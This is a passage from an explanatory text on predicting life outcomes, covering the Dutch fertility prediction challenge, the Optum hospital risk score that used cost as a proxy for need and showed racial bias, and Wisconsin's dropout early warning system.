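A perfect model has an F1 score of 1. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot do well by flagging everyone. Flagging everyone would give a recall of 100% but a precision of 15%, and an F1 of 0.26.

In a million people like those in the registers, 150,000 would have a child within three years. The model would correctly flag about 96,000 of them and miss 54,000. It would also flag about 79,000 people who would not have a child.

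Sivak and colleagues also tested a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, on a few demographic facts: age, gender, education, partnership status and existing children. Its F1 score on the registers was 0.19, compared with the winner's 0.59. This comparison somewhat overstates the winner's advantage, because the simple model flagged only people with a predicted chance above 50%, whereas the winning team had chosen its threshold to maximise F1. R² does not depend on a threshold, and by that measure the simple model scored 0.15 and the winner 0.35. This is still a clear improvement, and larger than the Fragile Families teams achieved over their four-variable model.

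### Comparing the registers with the survey

The best survey model, trained on 987 cases, had a precision of 91% and a recall of 66%, for an F1 of 0.76. This was well above the score for the register data, which had 4 million training cases. But the two scores are not directly comparable, because 22% of the people in the survey data had a child, compared with 15% in the registers, and F1 tends to be higher when the outcome is more common. For example, predicting a child for everyone would score 0.36 on the survey and 0.26 on the registers.

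The difference arose because people left the panel. If a member reported a birth in 2021 and then stopped answering, the organisers still knew the outcome, but they could not know it for a member who stopped answering without a new child, because a child might have come later. People without a new child were therefore underrepresented, a form of selection bias like that in the vaccine surveys.

To correct for this, Sivak and colleagues used the registers to fill in missing outcomes for survey members, which gave a training set of 1,688 people with a birth rate of 15%, and retrained the winning model. They then randomly removed parents from the survey's holdout set until the rate there was also 15%. Finally, they ran the best register model and the retrained survey model on the survey's original holdout set and compared their average squared errors.

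| Comparison | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| F1, original data | 0.59 | 0.76 (95% interval 0.68–0.83) |
| F1, birth rate matched in survey training data | 0.59 | 0.68 (0.59–0.76) |
| F1, birth rate matched in survey holdout data too | 0.59 | 0.63 (0.56–0.69) |
| Average squared error on the same 395 people (lower is better) | 0.12 | 0.09 |

The survey intervals are wide because the holdout set contained only about 88 parents. The winning model found about 58 of them and wrongly flagged about six other people, so classifying a few people differently would have changed its score noticeably. When the two birth rates are matched, the survey's interval includes 0.59, so the F1 scores alone no longer show that the survey model was better.

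The test on the same people is stronger evidence. The survey model's advantage of 0.03 had a 95% interval of 0.01 to 0.05, so it was probably not due to chance. It may partly reflect the training data, since the survey model was trained on members of the same panel and the register model on the whole country. The safer conclusion is that the registers' size did not make their predictions better than the survey's.

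Another flaw, in the registers, slightly helped the teams. Statistics Netherlands identifies some unmarried couples partly from the children they later have together, so a few births in early 2021 may have influenced the household type recorded for 2020, which most teams used as a feature. Without the people who might be affected, the best model's score fell only from 0.59 to 0.58, but one weaker model's fell from 0.50 to 0.36.

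### Two questions about intentions

Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people about their plans. Respondents said whether they thought they would have more children and within how many years they hoped to have the next one. Sivak and colleagues combined the answers into one nine-category variable and fitted a logistic regression to it. This model scored 0.64, higher than 62% of the teams' models. The best of those had dozens of other variables and scored 0.76.

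When the organisers removed all questions about intentions from the winning survey model, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The score of another model, built to search thousands of variables for useful patterns, fell from 0.71 to 0.54. Neither model could infer people's stated intentions from data on their jobs, income, health and relationships.

One of the nine categories is for people who were already expecting a baby, so part of this information is about pregnancy rather than intentions. The registers in the competition included no medical records that could reveal a pregnancy. Intentions were also an imperfect guide. People who hoped for a child within three years were considerably less likely to have one in that time than people who hoped for one within one or two. Perhaps some people in the three-year group were still looking for a partner, or changed their minds.

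### How much the extra records helped

A learning curve shows how a model's score changes as its training set grows. Sivak and colleagues retrained the best register model on random samples of different sizes and tested each version on the same holdout set. The model scored 0.50 when trained on about as many people as the survey had, and 0.59 when trained on all 4 million. But the curve was nearly flat beyond about 100,000 people, so the other 3.9 million added very little.

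The survey's curve flattened much sooner, at around 1,000 people. More respondents answering the same questions would probably not have raised its score much either.

The two sources worked better together. Sivak and colleagues took a version of the survey model that scored 0.63 and added the register model's prediction for each person as a feature, which raised the score to 0.68. To find out why, they varied the register model's training data. When the register model used only facts that the survey also contained, its predictions did not help if it was trained on 50,000 or 500,000 people, but they raised the score to 0.65 if it was trained on all 4 million. The rest of the improvement came from facts found only in the registers. The 0.02 gain from training on all 4 million people is the study's best evidence that millions of rows can still add something, but it is fairly weak evidence because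 a gain that small on 395 people could easily be chance.

### Simulating the predictive ceiling

Even a model with data on everyone's plans would make mistakes, because conception and pregnancy involve chance. To estimate how many mistakes chance would cause, Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which they knew exactly what determined each birth.

1. They took 1,231 women from the survey whose age, partnership status and intentions they knew, and drew from them at random, with repeats, to build an artificial population.
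2. Every woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years tried to conceive each month. The program gave her a random level of fertility and a random age of sterility, based on medical research. It then drew at random whether she conceived each month and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth.
3. Nobody else had a child, except for some randomly chosen women with partners whose contraception failed.
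4. A logistic regression learned from part of this population and predicted births in the rest, using only age, partnership status and intention.

No other facts about the women mattered in the simulation, so the remaining errors came from chance. To illustrate roughly how large such errors can be, suppose two women each have a 5% chance of conceiving in any month. To give birth within three years, they must conceive in roughly the first 27 months. Each woman's chance of not conceiving in that time is 0.95²⁷, or about 25%, so one could easily have a child within the three years and the other not, even though nothing in their records distinguishes them.

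The result depends heavily on how many births follow contraceptive failure, which nobody knows. About 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but some of these involve no contraception and may be partly predictable. If 1% of births came from random failures, the highest achievable F1 would be 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. If all 17% did, the limits would be 0.86 and 0.88.

The best survey model scored 0.76, which is 0.24 short of perfect. On these assumptions, chance in conception and pregnancy would explain between a quarter and a little over half of that shortfall, and between about a tenth and three tenths of the shortfall for the registers. The best survey model's precision was already as high as the simulation allowed, but its recall was lower. It found 66% of parents, while the simulated model found between 83% and 98%.

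Missing variables could explain some of the remaining gap, since the teams had no genetic data and the registers had no health records. Weak methods are a less likely explanation, because very different approaches reached similar scores and combining them in three ways did not help. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child. But models that learn from the same records will lack the same information, so their agreement cannot show whether those births were unpredictable or whether the registers lacked the facts needed to predict them.

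The other possible explanation is chance events that the simulation leaves out. In the simulated population, everyone who wants a child and has a partner starts trying at once, and nobody separates or changes their mind. Real people lose jobs, fall ill and meet new partners, so Sivak and colleagues think their ceiling is, if anything, too high. But some of the fertility differences they treated as random may depend on genes or health, and better data could make those predictable.

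*On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that researchers can't establish a final ceiling on prediction. They can only say how predictable an outcome is with particular data and methods, because nobody can know what future researchers will be able to measure. The limit also depends on the question, since predicting whether somebody will have a child is a different problem from predicting when. Yan and Rahal also co-wrote the PreFer study, which similarly acknowledges that its ceiling reflects current biological knowledge and contraceptive technology. The simulation therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how much a few known kinds of chance matter, but it can't establish the best accuracy any method could reach.

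### Acting on a prediction about one person

Suppose an official has the best register model's prediction for one resident. Without it, the official could put the chance that the resident will have a child within three years at 15%. If the model predicts a child, the chance rises to 55%, and if not, it falls to about 6.5%. The prediction is useful, but whether it is good enough depends on what the official plans to do with it.

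Sending a childcare leaflet to everyone flagged would reach 64% of future parents, and it would hardly matter that 45% of the leaflets were wasted. The same error rate would matter much more if an official refused someone a training place because she was likely to take parental leave, even leaving aside whether the refusal was lawful or fair. If she asked for a reason, the official could only answer that 55 in 100 people with records like hers had a child. Checking with a second model would offer little protection, because the best models tended to make the same mistakes.

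Some officials do not need individual predictions. A planner deciding how many nursery places a city needs wants a total, and Lundberg and colleagues point out that group averages can be accurate even when individual outcomes vary widely. Other officials could ask people directly, since two questions accounted for much of the survey's predictive power. But LISS members had nothing to lose by answering honestly, and people might be less frank if a job or a benefit depended on their answers.

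Salganik and colleagues, whose own four-variable model illustrates the point, advise policymakers to check whether a complex model beats a simple one, or an expert, in the setting where they will use it, and whether any improvement justifies the cost. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites other studies in which a single variable, or information about a neighbourhood or school district alone, predicted about as well as more complex methods. It also cites theoretical work by Juan Perdomo, who found that when help is very scarce, providing more of it usually does more good than targeting it better. Even an accurate prediction may not be useful if nobody can act on it effectively.

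### Other outcomes

None of this shows that human lives are unpredictable in general. Even comparing scores for different outcomes is hard, because what a given R² means depends on how common the outcome is. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that in the Fragile Families data, 23% of caregivers had taken part in job training but only 6% of families had faced eviction.

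Using different kinds of data can also change how accurate predictions are. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* bases the main finding, stated in its title, on essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Neither the Dutch registers nor the Fragile Families files contained essays, although it is unclear whether the finding would hold for children at school today.

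Lundberg and colleagues expect predictions of life outcomes from long-running surveys to usually have low accuracy, but they call this speculation and allow two exceptions. Prediction may work well over very short periods, or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one. A bank has both advantages when it predicts whether a borrower who missed the last three payments will miss tomorrow's, but it has much less information when it predicts at the outset whether Dana will fall behind within two years.

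## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The Dutch registers record births, so the teams in the competition could try to predict the outcome the researchers wanted to know about. Hospitals have no comparable record of which patients most need extra care. The developer of one widely used American risk score instead predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and hospitals treated the prediction as a measure of need. In 2019 researchers showed that Black patients had to be considerably sicker than White patients to get the same score.

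### What the score was for

Many American hospitals run care-management programmes for people with complex health needs. Patients get help from dedicated nurses and extra appointments with primary care doctors, who try to deal with problems before they become emergencies. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply such software to about 200 million people a year.

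*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. The paper did not name it, but news reports soon identified it as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum sells to hospitals. The tool used data from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left out race and trained the tool to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

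The hospital in the study ranked its patients by score and automatically identified everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For everyone above the 55th, it sent the patient's primary care doctor background information and asked the doctor to consider enrolment.

Ideally, the hospital would have ranked patients by how much the programme would help them. Ranking them by cost instead requires assuming that the sickest patients benefit most and that they will cost the most. The study tested the second assumption.

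### What the researchers found

The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Obermeyer and colleagues compared each patient's score with the patient's medical records for the year the score was meant to predict. They counted active chronic conditions, such as diabetes and heart failure, and looked at blood pressure readings and laboratory tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia.

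At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were also less healthy on all the clinical measures at any given score. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher. Their results on the main blood test for diabetes were 0.6 percentage points higher, a gap that earlier medical research links to a 30% difference in death rates.

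Comparing scores by race would not have revealed the bias against Black patients, and might have suggested that the score favoured them. The average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of the score and the average White patient at the 50th. Black patients also made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients above the upper threshold. However, they had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for White patients, so they should have scored higher by a wider margin.

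To estimate how much the score underselected Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction. They swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The second figure, the study's most quoted result, measures the disparity. It does not forecast what a better score would achieve, because the swaps relied on illnesses that doctors recorded during the following year, and no score could use those records in advance.

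### Two patients with the same illnesses

Suppose that Maria and Ruth both have diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease, equally severe. Maria lives near a specialist and sees her often. Ruth has no car, works shifts and misses appointments. Patients like Maria go on to cost an average of $32,000 a year, and patients like Ruth $28,000. The hospital's upper threshold corresponds to a predicted cost of $30,000, so an accurate prediction of cost puts Maria in the programme and leaves Ruth out. (The figures are imaginary.)

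Medical costs vary a lot from person to person. If the standard deviation is $40,000 and the developer has records of 400 past patients of each kind, the standard error of each average is 40,000/√400, or $2,000. The score would then rank Maria above Ruth about 92% of the time, and Ruth would have roughly a 16% chance of getting into the programme because the score happened to overestimate her costs. With 40,000 patients of each kind, the standard error falls to $200, so Maria ranks higher practically every time and Ruth has practically no chance of getting in.

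More records therefore made the score predict cost more accurately, even as it became worse for Ruth. The same thing would happen to a patient of any race who gets less care than their illness calls for. Leaving race out of the features does not prevent this, because last year's costs and procedures already reflect who got care.

In the study, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had fewer operations and specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that costs were lower because poorer patients have more trouble getting to a doctor even when insured, some doctors treat Black patients differently, and some Black patients have less trust in the health system. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned a Black doctor took up more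 of the recommended preventive care.

### Why the score looked accurate

A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Let R be the score, C the next year's cost and H the number of chronic conditions, and let E stand for an average. Then the study's findings are

E(C | R, Black) ≈ E(C | R, White), but E(H | R, Black) > E(H | R, White).

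At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who tested how well the score predicted cost, its target, would have passed it. But if Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, then Black patients with the same costs as White patients are sicker, and a score that predicts cost well for both groups will understate Black patients' needs.

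A second measure of what the hospital cared about, taken from medical records instead of bills, exposed this problem. Holding out some records to test the score, as the Dutch organisers did, would not have exposed it, because those records would contain the same target.

### Trying other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One model predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest, using records kept out of training.

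| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models did reasonably well on all three outcomes, so a developer could have defended any of them on accuracy. The choice of target affected who got in much more than it affected accuracy. The share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first row and the last.

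The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the records, features and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

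This is unusually direct evidence about what was wrong, because nobody added any records. It does not show that the product changed. The researchers hoped to include the improvements in a future version, but according to a report reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2019), Optum had not said whether it would adopt them.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the count can understate the needs of the same people whose needs the cost target also understated. None of the three targets measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. To learn that, a hospital would have to compare similar patients who did and did not get a place, ideally by assigning places by lottery among those near the threshold.

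### The case for cost

There are good reasons to predict cost. Insurers record it for every patient they cover, and it allows a kidney transplant to be compared with a year of asthma inhalers. Sicker people also cost more on average. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer himself calls cost "a very efficient way to summarize" someone's needs and says it is available in many datasets without any cleaning.

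Cost also mattered to the buyers. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) describes how insurers' newer contracts passed some of the financial risk of patients' care to hospitals and doctors. A hospital with such a contract loses money when its patients need more treatment than expected, so it has an interest in knowing in advance which patients will need more. The programmes also exist partly to reduce spending.

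But even a hospital that cared only about its budget would have had little reason to prefer the total-cost model, at least on the data in this study, because a hospital can save only the costs that better care would prevent. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing sudden declines in health that lead to very expensive treatment, and it increases spending on services such as primary care. The relevant column in the table is therefore avoidable costs. The model trained on total cost captured 18.7% of them and the one trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model trained on avoidable costs captured 21.5%, and it identified about 50% more Black patients than the total-cost model.

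Total cost is a sensible target for an insurer deciding how much to set aside for next year's bills, because the model predicts what the insurer needs to know. But cost is only a proxy for illness, and the trouble began when hospitals used predicted cost to decide who was sickest.

### Who set the objective and who accepted it

Optum's developers chose cost as the target, and their profession largely agreed. Non-profit hospitals, universities and government agencies built similar tools. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries, a professional body for people who calculate insurance risks, compared ten widely used algorithms, including Optum's, by how accurately they predicted cost. A hospital that consulted the comparison before buying would have learned which product best predicted cost.

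The hospital then bought the score and used it to offer places in a programme meant for people with complex needs. Its doctors decided about patients whose scores fell between the two thresholds. Each step looks reasonable, and the people involved in each could assume that someone else had checked whether cost was the right thing to predict.

Optum's reply suggested that responsibility lay with the hospitals that bought its model. The company welcomed the finding that the model was "highly predictive of cost", which it said was "what it was designed to do". But Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes the company as calling both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said that cost was only one of many pieces of information hospitals should use, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. It added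 that Impact Pro uses more than 600 clinical measures to identify gaps in patients' care.

The model did predict cost, and a hospital that buys a cost forecast should know that it is not a diagnosis. But Obermeyer and colleagues describe the score's stated goal as predicting complex health needs in order to choose patients for these programmes, and the hospital used it for that purpose.

The doctors' knowledge did not correct much either. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

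A doctor who sees one patient at a time could hardly have spotted the pattern. Patients were even less able to, since many do not know that such scores exist. The hospital could have found it, because it had both the scores and the medical records. So could Optum, which confirmed the problem in its own data after outsiders told it where to look. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spends less on Black patients with the same needs, so it is hard to call the harm unforeseeable. The case seems to be one of several organisations that each had the means to check but no duty to do so, rather than a responsibility gap. Because that duty was missing, some proposals would hold whoever chooses a system's objective responsible for it.

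### What regulators have done since

New York acted first, on 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared. The state's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* reports that the letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not".

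Federal rules took longer. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in the Federal Register (2024) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, these include software that assesses a patient's health or eligibility for care. A care-management score would probably qualify. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age or certain other characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination.

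The rule gives deployers a duty that nobody clearly had in 2019, but it focuses on a tool's inputs. A hospital would have had to identify Optum's score because it used age and sex, but its inputs would not have suggested a problem with race, because the problem was in what the score predicted. The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* warned that how hard hospitals must look would determine whether they really find and evaluate such tools. In 2025, the American College of Radiology described HHS's enforcement plans as unclear. In June 2026, after a court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions, HHS said that it would continue to enforce the protections against racial discrimination.

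A month later, in July 2026, the department also narrowed its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bars racial discrimination in any programme with federal funding. The regulations had covered practices that harm one racial group more than another, even if nobody intends it, and HHS removed that part. It argued that the old regulations went beyond the statute and gave hospitals an incentive to balance their decisions by race. It will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent.

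This matters a great deal in a case like Optum's, because the developers had excluded race and the study describes a bias that arose inadvertently from a reasonable-looking choice. In its letter, New York treated intent as irrelevant, but federal officials enforcing Title VI would now have to show intent. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling had already barred individuals from suing under Title VI over unintended effects. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, concludes that individuals are now "effectively without recourse" under that law, although the change does not apply to other statutes.

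Buyers are also about to lose a source of information. Since January 2025, makers of federally certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer in it, including its intended use, training data and performance. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these "model cards" to nutrition labels. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that a new federal rule will end this requirement on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to the tools. The responsible HHS office said that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Most public comments opposed the change, and some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who buy software and check its safety.

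A model card probably would not have prevented the problem with Optum's score. The company could truthfully have reported that the model had been tested on millions of patients and predicted cost very well. But a buyer could at least have compared the intended use with the performance measure on the card, and asked why a score meant to identify need was judged by how well it predicted cost. From the end of December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in the contract.

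### Whether hospitals still use cost

The evidence that cost was the standard target comes from the Society of Actuaries' 2016 comparison and the 2019 study, so it can't establish what hospitals are buying in 2026. Scientific American asked eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries about the findings, and all declined to comment, so even then the public had little information about which tools used which target.

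The way a developer is paid can also shape a system's decisions. Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance, and it pays the companies partly out of the savings from denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that the software approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. Clinicians therefore accepted more than half of the requests the software had failed to approve. These figures do not show what the software was trained to predict, or that the payments caused the refusals.

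## A school warning system that predicted well and changed little

The hospital's score went wrong because it used cost as a proxy for what mattered. Wisconsin wanted more students to graduate from high school on time, and its system predicted that outcome directly for each middle school student. It ranked students by risk fairly accurately, but after it had been in use for nearly a decade, researchers still could not tell whether it had helped anyone graduate.

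### How the warnings worked

About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, one of the highest rates in the country, but in 2019–20 the rate was over 94% for White students and 75% for Black students. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. It used more than 40 facts about each student, such as attendance, test scores, suspensions, race and family income, along with figures for the school. Every year the department trained new models on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. It takes years to find out who graduated, so the model that scored eighth-graders in 2020–21 was trained on data from students who were in eighth grade between 2011 and 2016.

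According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students in earlier years had graduated on time. Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points. A student's label depended on where the score and its margin fell relative to 78.5, a number the department chose to balance how many students got each label.

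| Label | Rule | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | score plus margin is below 78.5 | 11% | just under 70% |
| Moderate risk | margin includes 78.5 | 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | score minus margin is above 78.5 | about 83% | nearly 97% |

School staff could log on to a state website to see the scores and labels. The main users were high school counsellors, who used the site to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department advised schools to start with the high-risk group but did not require them to do anything, so a label could lead to tutoring, counselling or no action at all.

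The graduation rates in the table come from *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023), which followed about 215,000 eighth-graders. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the system gave the on-time graduate the higher score about 80% of the time. That is below the 86% estimated in the system's original white paper, *Of Needles and Haystacks* (Knowles, 2015), but far better than chance.

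As with the Dutch births, the system ranked groups well but left a lot of uncertainty about each person. About seven in ten students labelled high-risk graduated on time anyway. The scores were also too pessimistic, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored around 35 and non-White students around 60. Both scores are labelled high-risk, but a school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first.

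### Students on either side of the line

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the high-risk label helped by comparing nearly identical students who got different labels. Comparing all the students labeled high risk with everyone else would reveal little, because the high-risk students were already in more trouble. Suppose two students score 75.4 and 75.6. Adding a margin of 3 to each gives 78.4 and 78.6, and the first student is labeled high risk while the second is labeled moderate risk. The 0.2-point difference is practically meaningless, so if students just below the line graduate more often than students just above it, the label is the likely reason.

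This method is called regression discontinuity. The researchers fit a straight line to the graduation rates on each side of the cutoff and measure the gap between the two lines at the cutoff itself. The gap estimates

τ = E(Y_high − Y_moderate | score plus margin = 78.5),

where Y_high is 1 if a student would graduate on time with a high-risk label and 0 if not, and Y_moderate is the same for a moderate label.

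The estimate was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.0 to 11.6. For a moderate label compared with a low one, it was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1. A gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. If it applied to all of the roughly 7,000 students labeled high-risk in each year group, about 340 more would graduate on time, but the interval runs from about 140 fewer to about 810 more.

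The interval is this wide because only 1,888 students in districts that used the system were within a point of the cutoff. The other 213,000 records help measure the predictions' accuracy but provide almost no evidence about the label's effect. When Perdomo and colleagues widened the band to two points on each side, it included 3,461 students, and the estimate fell to 2.4 points with an interval that still included zero.

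The comparison may also miss some of the benefit. Counsellors could see the scores as well as the labels, and schools could set their own thresholds. A counsellor who gave the same help to students with scores of 75.4 and 75.6 would produce no gap at the cutoff, even if her help worked for both. The study is therefore better evidence about the label than about the whole system, which may still have helped students, though nobody has demonstrated that it did.

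### From a correct prediction to a good decision

A warning does good only if the prediction is right, someone acts differently because of it, and that action helps. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* criticizes developers for usually testing only the prediction.

Suppose that at one school a high-risk label raises a student's chance of getting a mentor from 10% to 30%, and a mentor raises the chance of graduating by 10 percentage points. The label then raises the chance of graduating by 0.2 × 10, or 2 points. The effect would also be 2 points at a second school where every labeled student got a mentor, nobody else did, and a mentor raised the chance of graduating by only 2 points. The two schools' graduation figures could look the same, even though the first needs more mentors and the second needs better ones.

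There is little evidence about what Wisconsin staff did with the warnings. About two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year, but staff could download every score in one visit, and the researchers had no record of the help each student received. García Mathewson (2023) reports in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that The Markup, a news site, found educators had not been properly trained on the labels, and that some students told its reporter they found the labels stigmatising.

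*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems* describes an employment programme that shows more clearly how a prediction can fail at this point. Researchers gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and the caseworkers largely ignored it.

Evidence on whether acting on warnings helps is mixed. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in which about half of 73 Midwestern schools, chosen at random, adopted a warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or students with low grades. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results. At Georgia State University, however, a six-year randomised trial of advising guided by student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. That trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

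### Ranking schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained two new models on the same students. One used all the data, and the other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, household income and spending per pupil. On records kept out of training, they then looked at the 11% of students each model ranked as most at risk. In the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the group chosen without it.

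The two groups were so similar because Wisconsin's school districts are highly segregated by income and race. Even the full model gave most students in the same school nearly the same prediction. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts.

The researchers argue that the remaining difference hardly matters. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate, then 1,000 places produce 50 extra graduates from either list. This assumes that help adds the same number of points for everyone. If it instead worked for a fixed share of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, the individual list would produce about a fifth more extra graduates, because 39% of its students would otherwise fail, compared with 32% on the school-based list. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to true. Students on the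 school-based list had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help.

A school-based list misses struggling students in good schools, but it is cheap and suggests remedies, such as smaller classes, that no individual score would point to. It also avoids using a student's own race. Lawyers quoted by García Mathewson said American civil rights law allows a government to classify people by race only for a compelling purpose, which is hard to claim for a label with no demonstrated benefit. Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the result would hold in a place as different from Wisconsin as New York City.

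### When waiting for more data makes the decision worse

A school that does act on its predictions has to decide when. Waiting improves predictions about individual students, because each year adds grades and attendance records, but some students leave in the meantime. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models this choice. Each person has a fixed probability of dropping out in each period. In every period, the planner gets one more signal about each person still enrolled, such as an exam result, and people with a higher probability of dropping out produce more bad signals. The planner can help a limited number of people and ranks them by their count of bad signals.

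The ranking can get worse as the signals accumulate. Students with the highest p are the easiest to identify, but they are also the first to leave, and the ones who remain are more alike and harder to put in order. Under some approximations, Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking can improve in the next period only if

Var(p)/(1 − E(p))² − O(1/√t) < C/t,

where the mean and variance are taken over people still enrolled after t periods, C is a constant, and O(1/√t) is a term that shrinks over time. The right-hand side is the gain from one more signal, which falls as signals pile up. The left-hand side is larger when people's risks are more unequal, so waiting stops improving the ranking sooner in an unequal population.

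Even when the ranking improves, late help has less time to work. If help permanently prevents a person from dropping out, its value at time t is 1 − (1 − p)^(T − t), the chance that the person would otherwise have dropped out by the final period, T.

In a hypothetical high school, 1,000 students start a four-year program, and the school has mentors for 100 of them. Students with a mentor never drop out. Of the 1,000 students, 200 are at high risk. Without a mentor, 30% of the high-risk students still enrolled leave each year, compared with 2% of the others. Over four years, a high-risk student without a mentor has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of leaving, and any other student without one has about an 8% chance.

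- The school acts at once on a rough ranking, which gives 70 of the mentors to high-risk students. This prevents 70 × 0.76 + 30 × 0.08, or about 56 dropouts.
- The school waits two years, by which time it can identify every high-risk student. But 102 of the 200 have already left. Mentors for the remaining 98 prevent 98 × (1 − 0.7²), or about 50 dropouts. The two spare mentors make almost no difference.

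Waiting is sometimes the better choice. If the school could identify every high-risk student after one year, it would prevent about 66 dropouts. If its ranking by then put only 80 of the 100 mentors with high-risk students, it would prevent about 54, slightly fewer than by acting at once. The rough data are already sufficient, in the sense used for the courier, if a better ranking would arrive too late to change which plan is best.

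Shirali and colleagues also calculate a time after which waiting longer is never worthwhile. It is half the total time available plus an allowance that grows as the budget shrinks. If the budget covers help for a tenth of the population, the allowance is at least eight periods. For four school years, that puts the calculated time after the end of school, so the result doesn't rule out any delay. Their simulations, which start from dropout rates in a national study of students that began in 1988, are more informative here. Larger budgets and more unequal risks both favour earlier help in these simulations.

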